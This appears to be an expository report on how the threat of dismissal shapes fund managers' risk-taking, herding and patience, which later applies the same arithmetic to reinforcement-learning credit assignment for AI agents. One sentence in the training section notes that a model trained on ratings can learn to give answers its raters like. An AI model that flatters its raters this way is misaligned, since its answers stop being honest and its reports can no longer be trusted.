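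Cornell and colleagues conclude that if sponsors use past performance at all, they should replace their best managers rather than their worst. This goes further than the evidence. The simulation spread money evenly over many funds, so it does not show that any particular loser will recover. It covers one period, which includes the technology crash of 2000, when many recent winners became losers together. It used mutual funds, whereas the round-trip comparison used managers whom real sponsors had dismissed. That comparison found no reliable difference in either direction. Sponsors can safely infer that three bad years are a poor reason to expect three more, but not that they predict good ones.

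### Tony Dye's two records

Some individual dismissals look disastrous, though the averages don't show it. Tony Dye was chief investment officer of Phillips & Drew, a London fund manager owned by the bank UBS. In the 1990s he decided that shares were far too expensive, moved clients' money into cash and avoided internet companies. Markets kept rising. The Independent recounts that by 1999 Phillips & Drew ranked 66th out of 67 British institutional fund managers. The Telegraph's obituary, quoted in Memex's *Tony Dye RIP*, estimates that clients missed £8.5 billion of gains and says the firm's funds under management fell from £60 billion to less than £35 billion.

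Dye left in early 2000. The Independent says that Phillips & Drew sacked him in February, while the Telegraph says that it announced his "early retirement" in March. According to Marshall's *Cold comfort for Dr Doom*, UBS denied having eased him out. In all these accounts, the market turned within about a month. Shares fell for three years, and global markets lost more than half their value. Phillips & Drew had not yet had time to change his strategy, so its results improved just after he left.

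Clients who had already left took the early losses and missed the recovery, which was the most expensive pattern in the worked example at the start of the report. The timing was not pure coincidence, because someone who bets against a rising market is furthest behind at its peak, so the pressure to dismiss that person is greatest just before the market turns. Professional Adviser's *The price of pessimism* notes that Julian Robertson, a celebrated American investor who also bought cheap shares, shut down the hedge fund firm Tiger Management at about the same time.

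But the shortfall had also reached record highs many times before, and the market had kept rising after each one, so nobody could tell in February 2000 that this peak was the last. Nor does the crash prove that Dye's strategy was correct over the whole period, because he had begun predicting it some four years before it came. The Irish Times' *Fickle market means 'bear' forecast could be right or very wrong* states the sceptical view: "Being right eventually doesn't count." A fall of 50% only undoes a doubling, so if the market rose from 100 to 220 and then halved, an investor who had sold at 100 would still have to pay 110 to buy back. Whether Dye's clients would have gained by staying throughout depends on when they joined and what they earned on their cash.

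Dye's later career is the opposite case, because investors who went to him for having been right in 2000 had no guarantee that he would be right again. He started his own firm, and by early 2005 his two hedge funds held more than €400 million, according to *Tony Dye* (Coggan, 2005). He was still pessimistic about shares. About seven years after he founded the firm, one of the funds, the Contra Fund, was down to $70 million after a poor year, as The Independent reported when Dye fell seriously ill.

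His housing forecast did worse. According to Trustnet, Dye predicted in late 2002 that an imminent crash would take at least 30% off the price of the average British home. In March 2008, more than five years later, a journalist was still writing that he "may yet be proved right". House prices did fall that year, but from a much higher level than in 2002. Anyone who had sold a house on his advice and rented would have had a long and expensive wait.

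People remember a dismissal followed by a crash far better than one followed by more poor results, which only confirm what everyone already thought. Years after Tony Dye left his job, another fund manager left his, and a well-known adviser told Trustnet, "I hope this isn't a Tony Dye moment."

Chance alone would also produce many such stories. In the imaginary pool of 1,000 managers, 469 trail the index over three years. If their clients dismissed them all, about 240 would beat the index over the next three years and seem to have been wronged. But about 225 of those 240 (94%) would have no skill and would simply have been luckier the second time. Each of the 240 stories would be true, but a collection of them would leave out the other 229 managers, who trailed again.

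### Why committees act before the evidence is in

Committees rely on three-year returns, despite how little information they provide, partly because members must explain their decisions to trustees, employees or taxpayers. Cornell and colleagues, quoted by Swedroe, report that consultants and trustees acknowledge choosing managers largely on past returns because this is "intuitive and thus defensible to investors". A member who keeps a losing manager has to defend that decision at every review, so it is easier to switch to a manager who has just beaten the index by 11.55% and justify the change once, using that record.

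Besides giving advice, consultants also shield sponsors from bad headlines, as Goyal and colleagues note. Public pension plans probably need that protection most, and they also made the worst choices. The two facts may be related, but the data cannot show which committee members were thinking of their own position.

Company boards face similar pressure. Fisman and colleagues (2014) suggest in *Governance and CEO Turnover* that boards make mistakes in dismissing chief executives when shareholders heavily influence the decision. They cite Jenter and Kanaan, who concluded that boards blame and credit chief executives for results that the executives don't control.

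Committees also rarely learn whether a dismissal was a mistake. The usual reports cover only the managers a sponsor currently employs. *Performance Perception and Manager Selection*, a set of slides for fund directors from the Mutual Fund Directors Forum, points out that such reports cannot show whether choosing managers adds value. To find out, a committee would have to keep tracking the managers it dismissed. Without that record, a committee that replaces managers too quickly has no evidence of its own that it is doing so.

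### Judging a decision by how it turned out

People also treat a bad result as evidence of a bad decision even when they know it isn't, which psychologists call *outcome bias*. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 American students 15 descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and extend his life expectancy by five years, but kills 8% of patients. Some descriptions were identical except that one ended in success and the other in failure. After a reminder to judge the thinking behind each decision, the students rated it from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct).

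The 20 students rated the physician's decision to operate 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs, success raised the rating by 0.70 points. The students rated the successful version higher in 44% of pairs, the failed version higher in 9%, and the two equally in the rest. The gap might have been wider if each student had seen only one version, since many remembered their earlier answers and repeated them. The sample was very small, but a later replication with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version, found a larger effect. The effect appeared even among people who said that outcomes should not count.

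Baron and Hershey do not conclude that people should ignore outcomes. A judge who does not know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably learn something from the result. An ordinary client is in this position, since a pension committee cannot see all of a manager's reasoning and the manager has a strong motive to make it sound good. The students in the experiment did not have this reason to rely on the result, because they knew the same probabilities as the physician. The experiment therefore shows that people rely on results more than they should, but it does not establish how much a client should rely on them.

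### What frequent checking does

Frequent reviews also encourage early dismissal. Most people dislike a loss more than they like a gain of the same size, and someone who checks an investment often will see more losses. Economists call this combination *myopic loss aversion*. Thaler, Tversky and colleagues (1997), in *The Effect of Myopia and Loss Aversion on Risk Taking*, tested whether it makes investors more cautious.

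In the experiment, 80 students divided imaginary money between two funds and had to learn from experience how each behaved. *Myopic Loss Aversion in Investment Behavior*, an undergraduate thesis that repeated the experiment with small changes, describes the design. The riskier fund gained 1% per period on average, with a standard deviation of 3.54%. The safer one gained about 0.25% and never lost money. In the thesis, some students saw every period's result and could change their choice each time. Others saw only the average of ten periods and had to keep their choice for all ten. After 200 periods, everyone made a final choice for the next 400.

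The riskier fund is the far better choice for those 400 periods. In the thesis's simulations, it had about a 0.01% chance of finishing behind the safer one. But someone who looks every period sees it lose money 39% of the time, compared with 19% for someone who sees ten-period averages.

Thaler and colleagues found that the students who received the most frequent feedback took the least risk and earned the least money, even though they had the most information. The researchers also raised all the returns enough to remove losses, without changing how much the returns varied. Students then accepted more risk, which suggests that the losses had put them off rather than the variation itself.

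The same arithmetic applies to a fund manager who beats the index by an average of 2.5 points a year, with a tracking error of 5 points. Suppose a client feels each point lost to the index twice as strongly as each point gained. At quarterly reviews, the average gain is 1.34 points, counting losing quarters as zero, and the average loss is 0.72, counting winning quarters as zero. Doubling the loss gives 1.43, so the manager feels slightly worse to the client than an index fund. At yearly reviews, the average gain is 3.49 points and the average loss is 0.99, which doubles to 1.98, so the same manager feels clearly better than an index fund to the same client.

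Other researchers have disputed how far the effect reaches outside artificial experiments. In response, *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk Taking* reports a much larger test of a related design, which included smaller returns, compounding and longer horizons. The effect appeared in every version. Professional traders also showed it in a field experiment described by the Behavioral Science & Policy Association, where those who received price information infrequently earned 53% higher profits than those who received it often.

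All these experiments measured how much risk people took, and none involved dismissing a manager. Their findings could plausibly apply to dismissals, since keeping a manager who differs from the index is also a choice to take risk. A sponsor who applied them could review returns once a year and still check every month for changes that returns would reveal too late, such as key staff leaving the manager or a change in the investment method.

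## How does the threat of dismissal change behaviour?

Fund managers face *career risk*, the chance of losing their job or their clients because of results in the evaluation window. They know roughly how clients will judge them, and some change their investments before any client complains. They can lower the risk by holding what other managers hold or by staying close to the index, but either choice can mean giving up a strategy they believe is correct.

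### Copying other managers

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that managers can have good reason to ignore their own information and copy someone else. In their model, two managers decide one after the other whether to invest in a project. Some managers are smart and others are not, but nobody knows which, including the managers. Each receives a private signal that the project is good or bad, which is informative only if the manager is smart. The managers care only about how smart they will seem once everyone has seen both decisions and the result.

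The model assumes that smart managers tend to make the same mistakes because they look at the same evidence, which sometimes misleads them all. *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) sets out a simple version in which two smart managers always receive the same signal. Suppose half of all projects are good, half of all managers are smart, and signals are right 80% of the time for smart managers and 50% of the time for the others.

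A manager who decides alone does best by honestly following the signal, because this makes the manager right more often. A manager who turns out to be right has a 62% chance of being smart, compared with 29% for one who turns out to be wrong, so following the signal leads to a better reputation on average.

Suppose manager A declines to invest, which reveals that A received a bad signal, and manager B then receives a good one. The two signals cancel out, so B thinks the project is equally likely to be good or bad. The table shows how likely others will then think it is that B is smart, if they expect B to act on B's own signal.

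| B's decision | If B is right | If B is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest, against A | 53% | 13% | 33% |
| Decline, with A | 65% | 46% | 56% |

Two smart managers would never disagree in this version, so B looks worse for disagreeing with A even when B is right. The difference is larger when B is wrong. B's reputation falls to 13% after a mistake made alone but only to 46% after one shared with A, which Moreno de Barreda calls sharing the blame. B therefore copies A regardless of B's own signal. Others can work this out, so they learn nothing from B's decision and B's reputation stays at 50%, which is still better than the 33% B could expect from contradicting A.

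This behaviour lowers clients' expected profits. Suppose a good project earns 3 and a bad one loses 2. A is right to decline, because after one bad signal the project loses 0.25 on average. Given both signals, it would earn 0.5 on average, so B's client would want to invest, but B declines anyway.

In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment on the original paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) found that copying is more general than Scharfstein and Stein had thought, because it can happen even when smart managers don't make the same mistakes. If good projects are slightly more common than bad ones and A invests, B will think the project is probably good even after receiving a bad signal. B then invests too, because B will look smart by matching the most likely result.

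The comment also compares this behaviour with copying by people who invest their own money. These people may copy earlier investors even without fear for their reputation, because the earlier decisions together can contain more information than what any one of them knows privately. Managers who all hold the same shares are therefore not necessarily doing so to protect their jobs.

Managers who have good evidence of their own ability are less inclined to copy. With the numbers above, Ottaviani and Sørensen's formula implies that B will contradict A if private evidence puts B's chance of being smart above two-thirds. Some less able managers then also contradict A to seem confident, though their clients would be better off if they had copied. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* makes the related prediction that decision makers with a high reputation copy less because one bad result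 does them less harm.

### Young fund managers

If career risk drives copying, the effect should be strongest among young managers, because employers know least about them. Chevalier and Ellison (1999), in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, tested this on 453 managers of American share funds between 1992 and 1994. They counted a manager as terminated if the manager left a fund and was running less money, or none, by the start of the next year. About 15.5% of managers met this definition each year.

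Doing 10 percentage points worse over a year raised the chance of termination by 7 points for a manager of average age, about 44, and by 14 points for a manager ten years younger.

For managers under 45, a bad year also raised the chance of termination much more than a good year lowered it. Each percentage point by which they trailed the market, after adjusting for risk, raised the chance by about 1.7 points, while each point by which they beat it lowered the chance by only about 0.3. A bet equally likely to put a young manager 10 points ahead or 10 points behind would therefore raise the chance of termination by about 7 points on average. The same bet would barely change the chance for an older manager.

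Employers seemed to punish unusual choices as well as poor returns. Among 35-year-old managers who trailed the market, those with a distinctly unusual mix of industries were 4.5 percentage points more likely to be dismissed than others with the same returns. Among those who beat the market, the estimated difference was 2 points, which could be chance. Chevalier and Ellison mention Jeff Vinik, who left Fidelity's Magellan fund in 1996 after the press criticised the fund's large holding of technology shares and its later move into cash and bonds. Magellan had beaten 80% of similar funds in 1995, when it held the technology shares.

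Younger managers invested more conventionally. The industry mix of a manager ten years younger than average was 11% closer to that of the typical fund. They also took less of the risk that makes a fund's returns differ from the market's.

This fits the theory but doesn't prove it. Some of the managers counted as terminated may have left by choice, and fund companies may give their more conventional funds to younger people. Younger managers also may not always be more cautious. Greenwood and Nagel (2008), in *Inexperienced Investors and Bubbles*, found that around the peak of the technology bubble, younger managers held more technology shares relative to their benchmarks than older managers. They may have been following a fashion, but these holdings moved them further from the index.

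Barber, Scherbina and Schlusche (2014) found in *Performance Isn't Everything* that fund managers' careers depend largely on returns and flows of client money, and partly on personal characteristics.

### Clients who leave when the bargain is best

A manager who resists the pressure to conform can still lose the money needed to carry on. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) studied specialists who buy an underpriced asset and wait for its price to recover. The specialists know what the asset is worth, but their clients see only the returns.

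Suppose the entire supply of an asset is worth $100 million. Pessimistic investors have pushed the price down by $30 million, and specialists have spent all $20 million of their clients' money on the asset, raising the price to $90 million. The specialists will make 11% when the price recovers. But first the pessimism gets worse, and the amount it takes off the price grows from $30 million to $40 million.

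If the specialists still had $20 million, the price would fall to $80 million. But they have less, because the fall has reduced the value of what they own. Clients who see the loss may also doubt the specialists' skill and withdraw money. The specialists then have to sell, which lowers the price further and causes another loss. The table shows where this process stops, depending on how strongly clients react.

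| Fall in the specialists' funds for each 1% they lose on the asset | Price | Money left | Return from buying at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because clients replace all losses | $80.0m | $20.0m | 25% |
| 1%, because clients neither add nor withdraw | $77.1m | $17.1m | 30% |
| 1.2% | $76.4m | $16.4m | 31% |
| 2% | $72.0m | $12.0m | 39% |
| 3% | $60.0m | Nothing | 67% |

The 1.2% row scales up Shleifer and Vishny's own example, and the other rows apply their equations to different clients. In their example, withdrawals do little harm because most of the extra fall in price comes from the specialists' own losses. In the last row, clients withdraw all the money at a point when buying and waiting would be certain to make 67%.

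The specialists can foresee this and buy less from the start. The table assumes they thought the pessimism had less than a one-in-six chance of getting worse. If they had put the chance at one in two, then in the 1.2% case they would have invested only $17.4 million at first and kept the rest in case the price fell. The price would have started at $87.4 million instead of $90 million. Shleifer and Vishny add that cautious managers may sell after a loss even when they don't have to, because a further loss could lead to much larger withdrawals.

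Withdrawing is still reasonable for clients who can't tell bad luck from poor judgement. If the asset were really worth $60 million, the same withdrawals would look wise.

Managers could protect themselves by making clients promise not to withdraw their money. Some hedge funds (lightly regulated funds for wealthy and institutional investors) require a commitment of one to three years. But this also stops clients from leaving bad managers, so Shleifer and Vishny expected such commitments to remain uncommon.

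*Hedge Funds Signaling and Optimal Lockup* uses a model fitted to hedge-fund data to estimate how far such promises help. The estimate is that, even with them, the average manager of a new fund gives up 1.46 percentage points of return a year to build a reputation. The estimate for managers who survive the first year is 0.80 points, which suggests that the pressure is greatest when a manager is new.

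### Staying close to the index

Moving towards the index can protect a manager well from dismissal. The manager in the earlier example beats the index by 2.5 points a year, with a tracking error of 5 points, and has a client who dismisses managers after a 10% drawdown relative to the index. The manager could put half of the fund into the index and run the other half as before. This would halve both the expected excess return and the tracking error, so the information ratio would stay at 0.5. The earlier formula for dismissal times gives these results, before fees.

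| Share of the fund run actively | Average yearly excess return | Average years to dismissal, skilled manager | No skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5 points | 8.8 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.25 points | 99 | 16 |
| 25% | 0.6 points | About 5,900 | 64 |

A skilled manager who gives up half of the expected gain by staying closer to the index has little reason to worry about the drawdown rule. The chance of trailing the index after three years is still 19%, but the shortfalls are half as large. An unskilled manager who does the same can collect fees four times as long before the rule applies. The client can't easily tell the two managers apart, because both records stay close to the index.

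Many clients require this caution by setting a *tracking-error limit*, a cap on how much a fund's returns may vary relative to the index. A limit of 2.5% would force the manager in the example into the middle row. A limit can make sense for a pension fund that employs many managers and wants to control its total risk, but it also restricts how much a skilled manager can add. With an information ratio of 0.5 and a limit of 2%, the expected gain is at most 1 percentage point a year before fees.

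Besides staying close to the index, fund managers can protect their jobs by holding safer assets. *Fund Managers, Career Concerns, and Asset Price Volatility*, by Guerrieri and Kondor, models managers who choose between risky bonds and riskless assets. In the model, when defaults are likely, managers without inside knowledge prefer the riskless assets because this lowers their chance of being fired.

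### Does distance from the index pay?

*How Active Is Your Fund Manager?* (Cremers and Petajisto, 2009) introduced *active share*, the percentage of a fund's holdings that differ from those of its index. A fund that puts 60% of its money into a copy of the index and 40% into shares outside it has an active share of 40%. Investors often call a fund a *closet index fund* if it charges for active management but holds nearly the same shares as the index.

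Cremers and Petajisto measured active share for American stock funds from 1980 to 2003. The funds with the highest active share beat their benchmarks, both before and after expenses, while those with the lowest, leaving out true index funds, trailed theirs. This seemed to show that managers who stayed close to the index were costing their clients money and that bolder managers were worth finding.

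Frazzini, Friedman and Pomorski (2016), in *Deactivating Active Share*, used the same data and disagreed. They found that active share was related to the benchmarks' returns but did not predict the funds' actual returns. Among funds with the same benchmark, higher active share went with worse performance as often as with better. On this view, the original result came largely from the type of index that high-active-share funds are compared with.

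Both sides had a commercial interest in the answer. The three critics worked for AQR, an investment firm, and Cremers has disclosed consulting for firms that offer funds with high active share. The two sides still agree about fees. *A Reality Check on Active Share* accepts that active share can help clients judge whether a fee is fair, even though it does not identify skill.

Cremers (2016), in *Active Share and the Three Pillars of Active Management*, gives the example of an AQR fund that had an active share of 49% and charged 0.69 percentage points a year more than an index fund. Only the 49% of its holdings that differed from the index could beat it, so they had to do so by 1.41 points a year to cover the extra fee. With an active share of 90%, they would have needed to beat it by only 0.77 points. The case against closet index funds therefore doesn't depend on whether bold managers have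 skill. *Do Mutual Fund Investors Get What They Pay For?* also reports that closet index funds do considerably worse on average than much cheaper index funds.

In *Patient Capital Outperformance*, Cremers and Pareek found that among funds with high active share, meaning holdings that differ greatly from the benchmark index, only those that typically held their shares for more than two years beat the market on average, by more than 2 percentage points a year. Funds that traded often generally trailed, even if they had high active share. Cremers connects this with Shleifer and Vishny's argument that strategies that need years to pay off expose managers to dismissal, so fewer managers attempt them and the opportunities last longer.

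That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Researchers who divide funds into enough groups will often find one that did well by chance. "Patient" also describes how long these managers kept their shares, not how long clients kept the managers. The study does not show that the other managers traded quickly or stayed near the index because they feared dismissal, and some may have done so because they had no better ideas.

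### Rewarding early failure

If the threat of dismissal makes people cautious, tolerating early failure might make them more adventurous. In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) worked out when this is true. In the model, an employee works for two periods and can use a known method, try a new one or do very little. The new method is less likely to succeed at first but might turn out to be better. The employer sees only the successes and failures.

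A longer example shows why early judgement matters. Suppose the known method succeeds in 60% of years. The new method either succeeds every year, with a probability of 30%, or never succeeds, with a probability of 70%. An employee who will work for ten years can use the known method throughout, or try the new one for a year and go back if it fails. The table shows the employee's expected pay under three rules, with 1 point for each success that counts.

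| Rule | Known method throughout | Try the new method first |
|---|---|---|
| Every success counts and the job is secure | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| Every success counts, but a failed first year means dismissal | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| The job is secure and the first year doesn't count | 5.4 | 6.5 |

Trying the new method first produces more successes over ten years, so it is the correct strategy. But the dismissal rule makes it the worse choice for an employee who cares only about pay. When the first year doesn't count, the advantage of trying the new method grows from 0.8 to 1.1 points.

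Manso concludes that the best way to pay people to explore is to tolerate early failure and reward later success. The known method is more likely to succeed early, so a bonus for early success encourages people to use it. In some cases the best contract pays more after an early failure than after an early success. The later reward is essential because an employee who is paid regardless of results has no reason to work.

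In the example, the correct strategy is to abandon the new method after a single failed year. An employee who used it for all ten years regardless of results would average 3 successes, half as many as with the known method, so the model doesn't support endless patience. The employer tolerates the failure so that the employee can learn from it and stay employed to use what they learned.

Ederer and Manso (2013) tested the idea in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* People in a laboratory ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, recipe and price. They began with a letter from the previous manager describing a strategy that made a reasonable profit. To find a better strategy, they had to move the stand and change the recipe, which usually lowered profits at first.

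One group received a fixed wage, another received half of the profits from all 20 rounds, and a third received half of the profits from only the last ten. By the final round, about 80% of the third group had moved to the best location, compared with about 60% of the fixed-wage group and 40% of the group that shared profits from all 20 rounds.

People in the fixed-wage group could fail without losing pay. They explored more than people paid for their results in each round, but less successfully than people who also had a later reward to work towards. Tolerating failure therefore helped, but it worked best when combined with the later reward.

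The researchers also told some people that their game would end halfway through if their early profits were too low. This threat of dismissal reduced exploration, and a payment to those who were dismissed partly restored it. The researchers assigned people to the different rules at random, so the rules very probably caused the differences. But the experiment lasted less than an afternoon, and the game was designed to contain a better strategy than the previous manager's. If the previous manager's strategy had already been the best, the same tolerance would have encouraged people to spend ten rounds exploring for no gain.

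### Scientists with forgiving grants

In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso looked for the same effect in real careers by comparing American biologists funded in two ways. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity, funds scientists for five years at a time, lets them change direction, and is fairly forgiving at the first review. Scientists who lose its support receive money for a further period while they look for other funding. The usual grants from the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, are often shorter, pay for a specified project, and are hard to renew without early results.

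The study followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s and compared them with others who had won prestigious early-career prizes. HHMI's scientists published 39% more papers than the comparison predicted, and 96% more papers that ranked among the most-cited 1%.

HHMI looks for scientists who are about to do outstanding work, so the people it chose might have done equally well on ordinary grants. To account for this, the researchers chose a comparison group of scientists who were already very successful, and gave more weight to those whose earlier records most resembled those of HHMI's scientists. This adjusts for differences visible in a publication record, but a selection committee may also notice promise that isn't visible there.

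HHMI's scientists also published 35% more papers that attracted fewer citations than their least-cited work from before their appointment. This is better evidence that HHMI did not merely pick rising stars, who would have no obvious reason to produce more flops. People taking bigger risks would probably produce both more hits and more flops.

That pattern makes a real effect more likely, but it does not show that tolerance caused it. HHMI also provided generous funding and prestige, and the money could partly explain the increase in papers of every kind. The study is better evidence for the effect of the whole package than for that of any one part.

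### When a reputation keeps failures alive

Career risk can also make people too patient. *Investment Busts, Reputation, and the Temptation to Blend in with the Crowd* (Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev, 2012) models people who delay closing bad projects because closing them would reveal that they were bad. They wait until a shock forces others in the industry to close projects, and close their own at the same time. Until then, the industry accumulates what the paper calls "living dead" projects.

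Managers share blame here as they do in Scharfstein and Stein's model, but the effect on timing is the opposite. A manager who can hide poor results may keep a strategy too long, while one whose clients see every quarter's return may drop it too soon. To avoid both errors, a client needs to make it safe for the manager to have a bad year and to admit that a strategy has failed. Manso's contract does this by letting the employee keep the job after reporting the failure.

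### From careers to training

Much of this arithmetic also applies to an AI model in training. In the ten-year example, the employee chose the known method under the dismissal rule because it averaged 3.8 points and the alternative averaged 3.0. Suppose a learning program scores a point for each success in a task that ends if the first attempt fails. The two methods would again average 3.8 and 3.0 points, and the program's updates would push it towards the known method.

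The young fund managers' caution applies less directly to reinforcement learning. A basic update pushes the program towards the highest average reward, so a gain of 10 points offsets a loss of 10. The program would learn to avoid risk only if the scoring rule cut off the gains, for example by giving full marks to any result above a modest threshold. It can also learn to copy others if the score rewards agreement, much as a model trained on people's ratings can learn to give answers its raters like.

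Developers can imitate Manso's contract by rewarding only later results. But while a person who hears about a new contract can respond immediately, as the lemonade sellers did, a simple learning program has to try the new method before the new reward can affect its behaviour. If earlier training has made the program almost certain to choose the known method, it may hardly ever try the new one, and changing the reward will then have little effect.

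## How does reinforcement learning credit actions that pay off late?

A learning program can drop a strategy whose rewards come late if it gives later rewards too little weight, or if each practice run stops before they arrive. Even when the program receives a late reward, it has to work out which earlier actions caused it, a problem researchers call *credit assignment*.

### Discounting

For each step a reward lies in the future, most reinforcement learning programs multiply it by a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 written as γ. If γ is 0.9 and each step is a week, a point ten weeks away counts as 0.35 points now. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) explains that discounting keeps the total reward finite when a task has no end. Developers often discount in tasks of fixed length too, to favor short-term rewards.

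Suppose that strategies A and B from the worked example continue without end. A earns 1 point a week, while B loses 2 points a week for ten weeks and then earns 4. Their discounted totals are:

A: 1 / (1 − γ)

B: (−2 + 6γ¹⁰) / (1 − γ)

B has the higher total only if γ¹⁰ is above 0.5, which requires a discount factor γ above about 0.933. The *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), is a rough measure of how many steps ahead rewards still count much in the program's choices. At the threshold, it is about 15 weeks.

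| Discount factor | Effective horizon | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 weeks | 10 | 0.9 |
| 0.933 | 15 weeks | 15 | 15 |
| 0.95 | 20 weeks | 20 | 32 |
| 0.99 | 100 weeks | 100 | 343 |

A program with a discount factor of 0.9 would never start B, but it would continue B if a run began four weeks in, when only six weeks of losses remained. With a factor of 0.99, it would accept up to 68 weeks of the same losses for the same later gains.

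Discounting has the same effect as a constant chance that the task will end after each step. A factor of 0.933 corresponds to a 6.7% chance of ending each week. If the task might end, the program is right to value B's later gains less. If it is certain to continue, the program rejects the correct strategy even though it has perfect information about both strategies.

Developers can't always solve this by setting the discount factor to 1. In Pardo and colleagues' tests on simulated robots, a standard learning program often became unstable at that setting. This happened mainly because the program's input didn't include the time remaining, so situations that looked the same led to very different total rewards.

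### Episodes that stop too early

An *episode* is one complete attempt at a task. When a task has no natural end, developers stop and restart it so that the program meets more varied situations. If the program treats the stop as the real end, it learns to maximise only the rewards that come before the stop. With 15-week episodes, it learns to choose A even with no discounting, because B has only just recovered its early losses by then.

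The remedy is to add an estimate of what the final situation is still worth. The table shows the effect with 15-week episodes and a discount factor of 0.95.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards before the stop | 10.7 | −5.2 |
| Estimated value of what follows | 9.3 | 37.1 |
| Total | 20.0 | 31.9 |

The program can learn this estimate without reaching week 16. Once B is profitable, every week looks the same, so the value *v* of being in that position must equal this week's 4 points plus 0.95*v*. That makes *v* 80, or 37.1 when discounted over 15 weeks. But if every episode started in week one and stopped by week ten, the program would never encounter a gain and could not estimate one. Pardo and colleagues therefore recommend starting episodes from varied situations.

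They tested the remedy on a small grid with two goals, one worth 50 points and the other 20. Each move cost a point, and episodes lasted only three steps. The standard program learned to head for the nearer goal. The program that estimated the rewards available after the episode ended learned to head for the better goal, even from squares where it could not reach that goal within an episode. In another test, a simulated one-legged robot trained on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also reports that the remedy significantly improved results on simulated walking tasks, and notes that developers often overlook this choice or leave it undocumented.

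When the time limit is part of the task, the program should take it into account. When Pardo and colleagues gave a hopping robot the remaining time as an input, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end. This was the right way to cover the most distance in the time allowed, but it would be a bad strategy for a robot that had to keep going.

### Two ways to learn from a late reward

A program can wait until the end of an episode and credit each action with all the reward that followed. This is *Monte Carlo* learning. Alternatively, the program can update its estimate of an action's value after every step, using the reward it just received plus its estimate of the reward from the next situation onward. This is *bootstrapping*, or *temporal-difference* learning.

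Suppose an episode has four steps and ends with a reward of 8. The program starts with estimates of zero and moves each estimate halfway towards its new target.

| After episode | Full return: every step | Bootstrapped: step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 7.5 |

With full returns, the first step gets credit immediately. With bootstrapping, credit for the reward moves back only one step per episode, and the first step's estimate takes seven episodes to reach 4.

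This delay is particularly harmful to strategies like B. Suppose a bootstrapping program runs B for a year at a time, starts with estimates of zero, doesn't discount, and replaces each old estimate completely. After *k* attempts, its estimate for starting B equals B's total for the first *k* weeks. The estimate is −2 after one attempt and −20 after ten. If A has been tried equally often, B's estimate overtakes A's only on the 21st attempt. Until then the program ranks A higher, even though every run of B has finished the year with 148 points. If it mostly repeats the strategy with the higher estimate, it may never try B 21 times.

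The full return avoids this delay and gives the right answer when averaged over enough episodes, but it is noisy. Suppose one first action is worth 2 points more than another, but 16 later events each add or subtract 5 points at random. Together, the later events have a standard deviation of 20 points. The program needs about 800 attempts with each action before the expected difference reaches two standard errors, the standard the fund client used. Bootstrapping reduces this noise because the estimated value of the next situation averages over many earlier visits.

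That estimate can also be wrong. *Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) describes a choice between two situations that look identical to the program but have different consequences. A bootstrapping program gives both situations the same average value, so it never learns which choice was better. A program that waits for the full return can learn this, though slowly if the outcomes are noisy.

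Learned estimates also seem to be least reliable when rewards come late, which is when they are most needed. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Outcomes to Steps*, using language-model agents doing simulated household tasks and online shopping. From the same point in a task, they tried several actions and ran each to the end several times. They checked whether the learned estimates ranked the actions in the same order as the results of these runs. For decisions furthest from the outcome, the ranking was close to chance. Some of this may be noise in the test, because a few runs cannot reliably rank actions of nearly equal value.

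Programs can blend the two approaches so that a reward immediately affects many earlier steps, the nearest ones most. In one common setting, an action 20 steps before the reward gets about 12% of the update. Harutyunyan and colleagues object that this assigns credit by how close an action is to the reward, even though the action just before a reward may have had nothing to do with it.

### One score for a whole attempt

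Developers often train language-model agents without estimating how good intermediate situations are. In a common method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), the agent attempts the same task several times and a program scores each final result. Every step of an attempt receives the same credit, which is the attempt's score minus the group's average. If one attempt in four succeeds and scores 1 while the others score 0, each step of the successful attempt gets +0.75 and each step of the other three gets −0.25.

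This works reasonably well for short answers, but agents' tasks can be very long. Zhang's survey of 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026 puts a single reasoned answer at about 500 to more than 30,000 tokens (word fragments). Agents commonly take 10 to 100 turns or more and use 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, found that a single final score becomes less informative as the number of steps grows.

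This can punish a correct step. Suppose an agent has to repair faulty software. It starts by reading the error log in half of its attempts and by guessing in the other half. It succeeds 50% of the time after reading the log and 10% of the time after guessing, so its overall success rate is 30%. With that rate as the group average, every step of a successful attempt gets +0.7 and every step of a failed one gets −0.3, including reading the log.

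Half of the attempts that begin by reading the log still fail because of a later mistake, and each failure makes the agent less likely to read the log next time. Over many attempts, however, reading the log earns an average of +0.2 and guessing earns −0.2, so the agent learns to read the log.

The number of attempts this takes depends on how much the step matters. In the example, about nine attempts of each kind are enough for the expected difference to reach two standard errors. If reading the log raised the success rate only from 30% to 32%, it would take about 4,300 of each kind. In one software-engineering set-up that Zhang cites, the average attempt used about 131,000 tokens, so 8,600 attempts would use more than a billion. The same attempts also provide evidence about other steps, so the agent does not need a separate set for each one.

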